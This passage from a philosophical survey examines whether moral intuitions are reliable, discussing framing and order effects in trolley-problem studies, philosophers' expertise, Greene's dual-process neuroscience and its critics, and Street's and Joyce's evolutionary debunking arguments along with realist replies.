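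Most experiments show each person only one wording, so they can't measure *f* directly. In one that Demaree-Cotton discusses, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling, and people judge whether the lie is worse if the buyer is a friend rather than a stranger. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% said it was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer.

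That is correct only if nobody would have moved in the opposite direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the totals. The same two percentages could arise if anywhere from 22% to 46% of people would change their answer, so the maximum possible accuracy is somewhere between 89% and 77%. McDonald and colleagues similarly point out that a difference between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person would change their mind.

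### Whether the error is large enough to matter

Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against Audi and other intuitionists, who think that some moral judgements need no support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument in five steps, which amount to this:

1. If we form moral intuitions in conditions that make them unreliable, and we ought to know it, those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
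2. Where framing effects influence moral intuitions, the intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many conditions.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So our moral intuitions in those conditions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but rejects the second as it stands. Eyesight is also sometimes wrong, and few philosophers conclude that we can't trust it without a supporting argument. Framing makes an intuition unreliable only if the framing is likely enough to have determined the answer. Where the studies she surveys found a significant effect, on average about 80% of people would have given the same answer to either version, by her method of counting. She thinks this is probably good enough to give an intuition some initial justification, though she admits her view about the cut-off is not very firm.

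Her 80% figure measures stability, not reliability. Even so, she has a strong case against Sinnott-Armstrong's original argument. His example of a belief too unreliable to be justified had a 45% chance of error. By the calculation above, framing effects alone would prove that much error only if 90% of people changed their answers, and no effect in her survey comes close. However, he did not claim that anything below 45% was acceptable.

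McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, present their results as evidence that intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. But their average of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points, close to hers, and their adjusted figure corresponds to about half that. The two sides disagree more about how much error is tolerable than about the size of the effect. McDonald and colleagues argue that the tolerable amount depends on what is at stake, since moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. That seems right, but it means that deciding how far to trust moral judgements requires making one.

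Framing effects outside the laboratory could also add up. If three irrelevant features of a situation each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgement, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them changed it. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody had studied how such effects combine. It was also unknown whether everyone is vulnerable some of the time or a fifth of people are vulnerable all of the time.

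She also expects framing to matter less for everyday moral judgements than for dilemmas. Research on other kinds of judgement has found weaker framing effects where people have strong opinions, and it is hard to believe that rewording a question would persuade most people that torturing a child is acceptable. This is reassuring about everyday judgements but less so about moral theory, because rival theories mostly agree about cases like torturing children. To choose between theories, philosophers use unfamiliar and difficult cases, where framing effects are likely to be strongest.

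### Whether training helps

Most of the early experiments tested people with no training in philosophy. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe the "expertise defence", the argument that such results don't show that trained philosophers are unreliable. Many philosophers would find this plausible. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it.

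Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the defence by comparing professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups. In their 2015 experiment, they looked for conditions that would shrink the effects. They asked half of the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Those respondents took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order of the cases affected their judgements just as much.

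The effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of other philosophers. There is no sign here that studying ethics makes people's judgements more stable. It would also be wrong to conclude that it makes them less stable, because the difference between specialists and others was not statistically significant and the comparison included only 99 specialists.

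Horvath and Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists showed some of them, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. So training may help a little with certain biases, even if it doesn't reduce the effect of the order in which people read trolley cases.

If principles were steadier than verdicts about cases, an inquirer could rely on principles when the two conflict. The evidence is mixed. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect of saving others. Many philosophers use the doctrine to explain why pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that in the first experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case before the push accepted the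 doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. He suspects that the order influenced many of these philosophers' verdicts, and that they then chose a principle to fit.

Choosing a principle because it fits one's verdicts is fine if the verdicts are sound. If the order of the cases produced the verdicts, the principle is based on an error. But the 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect of order on support for the doctrine. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 59% supported the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Verdicts about the switch case are clearly unstable, but it is uncertain how much that instability affects principles.

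### What to do when a judgement fails

Someone whose judgement fails the test can drop it, hold it with less confidence, or look for the feature that changed it. The best choice depends partly on whether their own answer changed or they only know that other people's did. If someone gives opposite answers to the same question in two wordings, and the question has one right answer, then only one of their answers is right. They should drop the judgement unless they can explain why one wording gives a clearer view of the case. If they know only that a fifth of people like them change their answers, they have a reason to be less confident, but not to drop the judgement.

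It is hard for people to find out which group they belong to, because someone who reads both versions will remember the first answer and may repeat it to be consistent or let it influence the second. Leaving several months between the versions would help, and so would asking separate groups of people. People's confidence that their opinions are stable is poor evidence that they are, since the philosophers who said theirs were stable in 2015 changed their answers as much as the others did.

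Looking for the feature that changed the judgement takes more work, but it can save part of the judgement. In the 2015 experiment, ratings averaged 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the drop and 3.7 for the switch. The push and the drop both use a person's death to stop the trolley, but only the push involves touching the victim. Replacing the shove with a lever therefore removed about half the gap between the push and the switch.

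Judgements about which features of a case matter morally, such as whether physical contact does, may be steadier than verdicts about the case itself. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes an earlier study in which framing did not affect people's judgements of relevance. About 60% of the philosophers in the 2015 experiment said that harming someone face to face is morally no different from harming them in a less personal way. Anyone who believes this should disapprove of pushing the victim only as much as they disapprove of dropping the victim through a trapdoor.

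## Using evidence about the brain

Experiments on wording and order can show that a judgement is unstable, but not where it comes from. We can also test a judgement by finding out which mental process produced it and asking whether to trust that process. For example, an examiner who learns that she marks more harshly when she is tired has a reason to recheck the last scripts of the evening. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer think that research on the brain gives most of us a similar reason to reconsider our refusal to push the man off the footbridge.

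Their argument concerns two families of moral theory. In a *consequentialist* theory, whether an act is right depends only on its results. Utilitarianism is the best-known example. A *deontological* theory holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Psychologists usually call it a "utilitarian" answer to approve of killing one person to save five, and a "deontological" answer to refuse, whatever the person's reasons.

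### The imaging studies

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked why most people would turn the trolley but not push the man. They suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotion. They tested this in two experiments, each with nine undergraduates. Each student read 60 dilemmas during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures oxygen in the blood to estimate which parts of the brain are most active. For each dilemma, the student pressed a button to call the proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

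Some of the dilemmas, such as whether to travel by bus or train, were not moral. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" and "impersonal". A dilemma counted as personal if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group in some way other than by redirecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included pushing the man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, while the impersonal ones included turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

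When the students considered personal dilemmas, they had more activity in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion (the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus). They had less activity in areas linked to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The second experiment reproduced most of these results.

Eighteen students is a small sample, and inferring an emotion from activity in a brain area is risky because most areas have several functions. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, cite later research in which activity in much the same network depended on how much detail people were holding in mind, not on the emotional tone of the experience. They also note that the 2001 study compared kinds of dilemma, so it did not show that people who approved of pushing the man were using different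 brain areas from people who refused.

The 2001 study also measured how long the students took to answer. Greene and colleagues expected students who approved of a personal harm to answer slowly, because they would first have to overcome an emotional reaction. "Appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas did take longer, averaging 6.8 seconds against 5.0 for "inappropriate" ones.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) explains why these averages are misleading. In one of the personal dilemmas, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Almost everyone rejects this at once. Quick refusals like these lower the average response time for "inappropriate" answers, even if people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge take just as long as people who agree to. When another team removed the dilemmas in which almost nobody approved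 of the act, the predicted pattern disappeared. *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), a work in progress, concedes that the reaction times don't support Greene's conclusion, but denies that the original statistical test was invalid.

A larger imaging study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004), did compare the two answers. It analysed results from 32 new participants together with those from nine earlier ones. In one dilemma, participants had to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find and kill everyone in hiding. When people gave the utilitarian answer to hard cases like this, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area linked to abstract reasoning and self-control, but also in the posterior cingulate,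 which the 2001 study had treated as an emotional area.

### The dual-process account

Greene explains these findings by proposing that two mental processes compete to produce a moral judgement. A fast, automatic, emotional process creates a strong aversion to pushing the man, while a slow process that takes effort compares five deaths with one. Most people turn the trolley at the switch because little emotion opposes the comparison, but on the footbridge the emotional reaction usually wins.

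This dual-process account reverses the traditional view, which associates deontology with reason, largely because of Kant, and consequentialism with sympathy. Greene thinks deontological philosophers mostly construct justifications for judgments they have already made emotionally.

If utilitarian answers take mental effort, then people who are busy with something else should give them more slowly or less often. Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008. Participants read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time while a stream of digits ran underneath. Some also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as the account predicts. It did not make utilitarian answers less common.

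Greene and colleagues suggested that the participants had noticed the interference and pushed through it. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this makes sense only if the participants already knew they wanted to give the utilitarian answer. This is a good objection, because on Greene's account the slow process is what leads people to that answer.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) had people memorise a pattern of dots while they considered a dilemma. Those with a harder pattern were less willing to kill one person to save five, but the pattern's difficulty made no difference when the act would save 500. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, found no significant difference in moral judgments between 143 people under a mental load and 168 without one. They also made 543 people answer quickly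 and 559 wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers slightly more often (48.6% against 45.3%), which is, if anything, the opposite of what the account predicts. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* lists several studies in which load did reduce utilitarian choices and describes the question as still debated.

### Patients with brain damage

A scan can show only that a brain area is active while someone makes a judgement. If people judge differently after the area is damaged, that is better evidence that it contributes. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes involved in emotion. They gave the patients dilemmas adapted from Greene's. In the hard personal cases, such as the footbridge, the patients endorsed the utilitarian option more often than the matched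 comparison group did.

Six patients are very few, but two other teams have reported the same tendency, according to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, adds that such patients typically differ from other people only when a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone by their own act. In those dilemmas, they also answer faster and show less of the change in sweating that accompanies emotion. Healthy people with stronger sweating responses are less willing to endorse the harm.

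This is the best evidence that emotion contributes to the refusal to push, but it is weaker evidence that the patients reason better without that emotion. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that the damage extended into a part of the prefrontal cortex that Greene had linked to utilitarian reasoning, so the patients had not simply lost an emotional reaction. Greene replied that the part needed for such reasoning was intact.

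The patients are not generally unemotional either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making*, patients with this damage were more likely than others to refuse unfair offers, which looks like excessive anger. They also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and overlook what the agent intended. Someone who tries and fails to poison a colleague causes no harm, but few moral theories imply that the attempt is innocent.

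Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues found that patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are best known for their role in memory, chose the utilitarian option less often than a comparison group and were more emotionally aroused. This would be a poor reason to conclude that good memory makes people utilitarian and that utilitarianism is therefore right. Berker makes a related point, that anyone who recommends ignoring what the ventromedial area contributes is in effect advising us to be more like the patients with damage there, many of whom make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

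### Quick utilitarian answers and what they measure

On a simple version of the dual-process account, people first feel that sacrificing one person would be wrong, and some then correct this by thinking harder. Bago and De Neys (2019) tested this by asking people for two answers to each dilemma: the first that came to mind, and another after they had thought about it.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of responses |
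|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | About 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | About 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | About 10% |

The correction that the account describes was uncommon. Of the people who ended with a utilitarian answer, 87.5% had given it from the start. Greene could plausibly reply that people can compare five with one in a moment, but then speed no longer separates the two processes, and it is harder to explain why only one of them should count as automatic. A meta-analysis by Baron and Gürçay (2017) also found no convincing evidence that a slow utilitarian process sometimes overrides a fast deontological one.

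Guy Kahane has questioned whether these experiments are about utilitarianism. He and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional philosophers to classify dilemmas of the kind Greene used. The philosophers judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. For example, the architect who wants to get rid of his boss has no utilitarian justification for murdering him, so approving of the murder would not be a utilitarian judgement.

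In 2015, Kahane and colleagues argued that even a willingness to push the man does not reflect an impartial concern for the greater good. A utilitarian accepts harming one person to help more people, but also thinks that strangers matter as much as friends and family. Sacrificial dilemmas measure the willingness to harm but not impartiality. Someone might approve of the push because they care equally about all six people, or because they don't much mind killing. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports evidence for the second explanation.

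Greene and others replied in 2018 that such judgements do reflect concern for the greater good, which becomes visible when a statistical method separates people's concern for the total outcome from their reluctance to cause harm. Each side may be right about different people. If so, a utilitarian answer from someone we know nothing else about is poor evidence of how they reasoned.

It may also be poor evidence of what the person would do. In a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, participants believed that five mice in a cage were about to receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse instead. Only 16% let the shock go to the five, compared with 34% of people who merely read about the choice. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

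In December 2025, Quinlan and Cohen went further and argued that the dual-process account has become unfalsifiable. Researchers label an answer "utilitarian" or "deontological" and then infer from the label which process produced it. This works only if people have no other way of deciding, each process always favours the same answer, and neither process ever makes a mistake. If half of the respondents turn the trolley, they may have reasoned as utilitarians and the rest as deontologists, but the result would be the same if everybody had guessed.

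Their alternative has a single process, in which people gather evidence about which option they value more until one is far enough ahead. Decisions are slow when the two values are close. In this model, reluctance to push the man is a bias towards doing nothing, so people need more evidence before acting. Quinlan and Cohen say that the model explains over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times. Cohen helped to develop it, so independent tests would be valuable.

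The claim that utilitarian answers come from reasoning and deontological ones from emotion now looks doubtful. There is better support for the more modest claim that many people are averse to injuring someone by their own physical act, and that this aversion influences their answers about the footbridge case. Even the single-process model needs something to produce the bias.

### From the brain to a moral conclusion

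Greene and colleagues called their 2001 conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Singer and Greene later used the research to argue for a moral conclusion. Singer's argument, from 2005, runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge the footbridge and the switch differently because killing someone at close quarters provokes a strong emotional reaction and killing at a distance does not.
2. We have this reaction because for most of human evolution people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or using a stick or stone.
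3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible two hundred years ago.
4. So the reaction gives us no reason to think that pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley.

Greene's argument, from 2008, depends less on evolution. He accepts Berker's summary of it as broadly fair, with a more cautious conclusion:

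1. The emotional process behind deontological judgements responds to whether a harm is personal.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So we have reason to doubt deontological judgements, and no matching reason to doubt consequentialist ones.

Each argument contains a moral premise, which is Singer's third step and Greene's second. Berker mainly objects that the conclusions rest on this premise and the neuroscience adds no support. If it is irrelevant whether a harm is personal, then a judgement that depends on this is suspect whether it came from an emotion or from calm reasoning, so Greene's argument is just as strong without the word "emotional".

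The brain findings would matter more if the moral premise were replaced with the claim that emotional judgements are unreliable, but emotion may be how people notice some moral facts, as when a passer-by is horrified to see a gang burning a cat. Saying that evolution produced the emotion doesn't help either, because evolution also produced the ability to count the people on the track.

Berker also doubts that Greene has identified the feature that deontological judgements respond to. In a case devised by Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will hit and kill someone standing nearby. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although it meets all the 2001 criteria for a personal harm. If deontological judgements respond to something subtler than closeness, that feature may be morally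 relevant. A deontologist can also accuse utilitarians of misjudging what is morally relevant, because when they add up lives they ignore the fact that the person who loses is not one of the people who gain.

Greene replies with an example about juries. Research has found that the defendant's race affects verdicts in capital cases. To conclude that some of these verdicts are unfair, we also need the moral premise that race should be irrelevant. Greene thinks it would be absurd to say that the research therefore contributes nothing to the conclusion. He concedes that his argument doesn't require brain scans, because other kinds of psychological evidence could support the same theory. Roskies (2018) notes that all parties to the dispute agree that neuroscience does not lead directly to an ethical conclusion.

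The jury example shows that psychology can bear on ethics. But it doesn't refute Berker's narrower claim that brain findings add nothing once we know which features a judgement responds to, because the jury research compared verdicts and required no brain scans.

### What the pushing experiment supports

Greene's most useful evidence for his moral argument also came from comparing verdicts. In 2009, he and his colleagues gave four groups of people different versions of the footbridge case and asked whether the act was morally acceptable.

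| How the agent makes the man fall | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

People's judgments depended on whether the agent used the force of their own muscles, which Greene calls "personal force". Touching the man made almost no difference, since people judged pushing him with a pole as harshly as pushing him by hand. Distance made little difference either. The researchers also asked about people's expectations, in case they privately assumed that a push was less likely to work. Adjusting for these expectations reduced the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

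Few people, on reflection, think it matters whether a killer uses a pole or a trapdoor. If it doesn't, at least 26% of people would judge one of the two cases wrongly. Greene's argument is strong here, and it doesn't assume that utilitarianism is true.

This evidence also supports less than Greene wants. About 41% of people thought it wrong to drop the man through the trapdoor from the bridge, and personal force can't explain their answer. The same series of experiments found that people also respond to whether a killing is a means or a side effect, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect. And if the pole and the trapdoor are morally alike, we can make our judgements consistent by accepting both or by rejecting both. The percentages don't show which we should do. A utilitarian will say that the muscular effort makes using the pole seem worse than it is, while a deontologist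 can say that using a switch makes the killing seem less bad than it is, much as a bomber pilot may feel less than a soldier with a bayonet.

### Unfamiliar problems

Greene needs a further reason to distrust the emotional reaction itself, and he offered one in 2014. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick and good for ordinary scenes, and a manual mode, which is slower but can adapt to unusual ones. The argument can be set out in five steps:

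1. An automatic response is likely to suit a problem only if trial and error has shaped it, through biological evolution, through culture or through the individual's own experience.
2. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, in that none of the three has given us enough experience of them.
3. It would take extraordinary luck for our automatic responses to handle these problems well.
4. Deontological judgements depend mainly on automatic responses, and consequentialist judgements mainly on deliberate reasoning.
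5. So when a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should give less weight to deontological judgements.

This version relies more on psychology, because we would need to know which judgements are automatic and what experience shaped them. It is also sensible advice in many cases, because a feeling that evolved for life in a small group may be a poor guide to a decision that affects millions of strangers.

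The fourth step has the weakest evidence, because Bago and De Neys found so many immediate utilitarian answers. The argument would then also count against quick utilitarian judgements about unfamiliar problems. The first step has a different problem, which is that trial and error improves a response by some standard of success, such as having surviving children or getting on with the neighbours, and a response can meet that standard without being morally right. So familiarity does not guarantee that an automatic moral response is accurate.

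Deliberate reasoning also needs judgements to start from. Someone who carefully reasons that five deaths are worse than one relies on the judgement that each death counts equally and that the numbers can be added. That judgement may well be true, but reasoning carefully from it does not make it true. It is also unclear whether the footbridge case counts as unfamiliar, since people were pushing each other off high places long before there were trolleys.

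### How an inquirer can use the evidence

The most secure use of this research is to show someone that their judgement responds to a feature they on reflection consider irrelevant. A woman who condemns using the pole but accepts using the trapdoor, and says that the use of muscle makes no moral difference, has to revise at least one of these views, even if nobody has persuaded her of a moral theory. If she thinks that using muscle does matter, perhaps because it requires a more ruthless kind of person, the evidence gives her no reason to revise her views.

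Brain evidence can help to identify the features that influence people's moral judgements. Berker imagines that a brain area known to distinguish intended from unintended acts becomes active when people consider certain dilemmas. Researchers could then test whether people's judgements depend on intention. He compares the brain evidence to a mathematician's suggestion to try a particular theorem. The suggestion may lead to a proof, but it is not part of the proof. Similarly, if an experiment showed that people's judgements depended on intention, people would still have to decide whether intention should matter.

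An alien scientist could repeat Greene's experiment on human volunteers and get the same percentages. To conclude that the humans were making a mistake, it would also have to judge that personal force is morally irrelevant. That might seem too obvious to need an argument if its species felt no alarm at pushing someone, but a human could fairly ask whether it seems obvious only because the alien lacks the feeling. Scanning the alien's brain would not settle that question, because someone would still have to decide whether the alien was missing something that matters.

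## Asking whether evolution led us towards moral truth or away from it

Singer used evolution to discredit one moral reaction, the horror of killing at close quarters, and relied on other moral judgements to do it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a more general argument, which threatens all moral judgements. She argues that if moral truth does not depend on our attitudes, natural selection has probably left us wrong about most of it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses its support because of how it came about.

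Street would give up realism rather than accept that we are wrong about most of morality, because she finds that conclusion so implausible.

### Street's dilemma

The argument covers all evaluative judgements. These include moral judgements, but also judgements about what is good for oneself and what one has reason to do. It runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
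2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the evaluative truth, or that it pushed our ancestors towards the truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, unless we have been astonishingly lucky.
4. If it pushed our ancestors towards the truth, that must be because recognising evaluative truths helped them to survive and have children, which is a poor scientific explanation.
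5. So a realist has to accept either an implausible scepticism or bad science.

To support the first step, Street lists judgements that people make in almost every culture, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return a kindness. She then argues that a creature with opposite judgements, which felt it ought to injure whoever had helped it or saw danger as a reason to go closer, would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

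Street claims that natural selection favoured simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to help someone who has helped us, and that these tendencies influenced people's moral judgements once they could talk and reflect. Nobody inherits the belief that one ought to return a kindness. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by other males, we would probably have different views about infanticide.

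Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but she thinks any good causal explanation of our values creates the same problem if it leaves out moral truth. A realist who attributed human values entirely to culture, for example, would still have to say whether culture had led us towards the truth.

If the realist says that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, Street compares our situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but we shouldn't expect to. The realist could reply that people can also correct their course by reflecting on their judgements. Street answers that we can assess an evaluative judgement only by relying on other evaluative judgements, so if evolution distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we would use to correct the rest. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge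 from Debunking?*, agrees that moral reflection is not independent in the way the reply requires. Removing contradictions and factual mistakes will bring us closer to the truth only if enough of the remaining judgements were right to begin with.

Suppose instead that selection pushed us towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured giraffes for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks that another explanation, the adaptive link account, is better. On that account, the judgement that we should help those who help us connects a situation with a useful response, rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Ancestors who made the judgement did better because of how it made them behave, whether or not it was true.

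The adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account because it doesn't mention evaluative truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator can save a creature's life, but a non-natural moral fact can't physically harm anyone, so it is hard to see what an ancestor would have gained by noticing one. The adaptive link account also explains more. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and many of us now think this is wrong, so a defender of tracking can hardly say that the tendency evolved because outsiders matter less.

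*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's argument, finds gaps in this explanation. The explanation works only if judging that we should do something gives us a fairly strong motive to do it, and some judgements, such as that an act is permitted but not required, don't obviously motivate us. It also doesn't make clear why our ancestors needed judgements at all, when the motives alone would have produced the same behaviour. These criticisms are fair, but they don't support the tracking account, because a fuller explanation could fill the gaps without mentioning moral truth either.

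Street argues that evolution's influence is a problem for naturalists too. Evolution did equip us to notice many natural facts, but naturalists must still find out *which* natural facts are the moral ones. They start from judgements such as "Hitler was depraved" and work out what natural features such a person has. If evolution distorted those judgements, it will distort the identification too. Her objection applies only to naturalists who think the right identification would stay the same whatever anyone valued, because she defines the others as antirealists.

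### Joyce's version

Richard Joyce made a similar argument the same year in *The Evolution of Morality*. He imagines someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that the belief came from a pill somebody slipped them. The belief happens to be true, but the person should stop relying on it until they find some evidence. Joyce thinks evolution gave us our moral beliefs in much the same way, since we would have them whether or not there were any moral facts.

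Newnham (2019) distinguishes the two arguments by their targets. Street attacks realism, while Joyce attacks the justification of moral judgements in general and ends up a moral sceptic. Street can still believe that torture is wrong, as long as she gives up the idea that this is true independently of what anyone values, but someone who accepts Joyce's argument has to suspend judgement about whether torture is wrong.

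Street's argument does not by itself rule out Joyce's conclusion. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that it shows at most that either realism is false or we should be sceptics. Someone who finds scepticism easier to accept than antirealism could accept every step and remain a realist. In a doctoral dissertation, Guzmán (2026) likewise describes debunking arguments as a threat to realism's epistemic standing, which could be poor even if realism were true.

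The comparison with the pill depends on what is wrong with the belief about Napoleon. If the problem is that the battle did not help cause it, the principle is too strong. In Schechter's example, I can know that tomorrow's newspaper will exist, even though it does not exist yet and so has not caused my belief. My belief and the newspaper are connected because facts about the publisher explain both.

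### Facts that explain both the belief and its truth

Several realists have looked for a third factor that could explain both why we hold our moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true. Philosophers call this a third-factor reply. David Enoch's third factor is survival. He assumes that "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good" (quoted in Klenk 2017, *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*). Selection caused us to value things that help us survive. If survival is good, those things are also good, at least as means to it. Our beliefs would then roughly match the truth even though moral facts had caused none of them.

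In his version, Erik Wielenberg suggests that anyone with certain mental abilities has rights, and that the same abilities lead people to believe they have rights. If so, any creature able to form this belief has the abilities that make it true.

Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that our ancestors left more children if they took pleasure in nutritious food, sex, their children's welfare and status in the group, so selection spread the tendency to enjoy these things. People came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who has it, most of the things we came to value are good for us. On this view, evolution determined which things we find pleasant, and so produced both their value and our belief that they are valuable, but it did not make pleasure itself good.

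These replies succeed against one step of Street's argument, her claim that selection could have pushed us towards the truth only if recognising it helped our ancestors to reproduce. If Skarsaune is right, our beliefs could match the truth even if recognising it never helped our ancestors to reproduce.

It is less clear how much of morality they save. Skarsaune's assumption is about what is good for the person who feels the pleasure, so we can learn little from it about what people owe each other or whether to push the man off the footbridge. He replies that evolved tendencies unconnected with pleasure and pain have a weaker hold on us. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders have lower status. But even if we can reject those tendencies, we still need to know whether we are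 right to do so.

The most common objection is that third-factor replies assume a moral claim when moral claims are in question. Street compares this to counting six chairs in a room, noting that evolution gave us the ability to count them, and concluding that evolution made our eyesight reliable. She thinks a better defence of eyesight is that solid objects can injure or feed us, so creatures that detected them accurately tended to survive. This defence also relies on eyesight in the end, but she thinks it still gives us some reason to trust our eyes.

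*Applications in Metaethics* disputes this. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and halfway through we read that careful inspectors destroyed all the inaccurate books of this kind. That passage gives us no reason to trust the book. By the same reasoning, the elaborate defence of eyesight is no better than the simple one, and ethics is in no worse a position than perception. The comparison helps a realist who objects to ethics being singled out for doubt, but it defends moral judgement only by weakening the case for trusting eyesight.

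Andrew Moon argues that it can be legitimate to rely on a belief that is under suspicion. He imagines a pill that ruins the reasoning of 95% of the people who take it. Before taking it, someone learns from a trustworthy scientist that they are among the immune 5%. Moon thinks they can still trust their own mind afterwards, even though they need that mind to remember what the scientist said. Klenk objects that a person who isn't immune could have an equally vivid false memory of the same conversation. He also argues that moral realists are not in the position of Moon's patient, because humans have no moral beliefs from before evolution began to influence them.

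A different objection applies even if we grant the moral assumption. *What's the coincidence in debunking?* (Bhogal, 2022) describes a boy who throws two balls too high. They collide and fly off in different directions, and each lands on a piano on a balcony and strikes a high A. The collision explains both notes, but it is still a coincidence that they are the same. Similarly, survival might explain both why we hold certain beliefs and why they are true, but leave it a coincidence that our beliefs match the truth.

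Bhogal finds the same reasoning in cosmology. Radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction. On some versions of the Big Bang theory, the distant regions that emitted it could never have influenced each other. The early state of the universe would explain each region's temperature, but physicists still counted the match as a strong reason to reject those versions.

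Schechter is more sympathetic. He thinks a realist may use moral beliefs to explain why moral beliefs are reliable, because the complaint is that the realist's own views don't fit together, and the realist can answer it by showing that they do. He thinks third-factor replies are the realist's best hope, but he isn't satisfied with any he has seen.

### Judging our reliability with and without moral beliefs

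Richard Chappell argues that we would judge another species' moral reliability by what its members believed and did. We would think they were broadly right about morality if they were sympathetic and helped each other to flourish, whatever process had made them so, but not if they enjoyed torture. He sees no reason not to look at the content of our own judgements too. Parfit made a related point about a clock. Nobody could show that it was right without assuming something about the time, but it might still be right.

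Street compares a realist who reasons this way to someone who insists, before hearing the result, that she has won the lottery. Evolution might have given us any of countless coherent systems of values. Chappell replies that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how the draw works. No draw selected the moral truth, so we needn't think pain is as likely to be good as bad.

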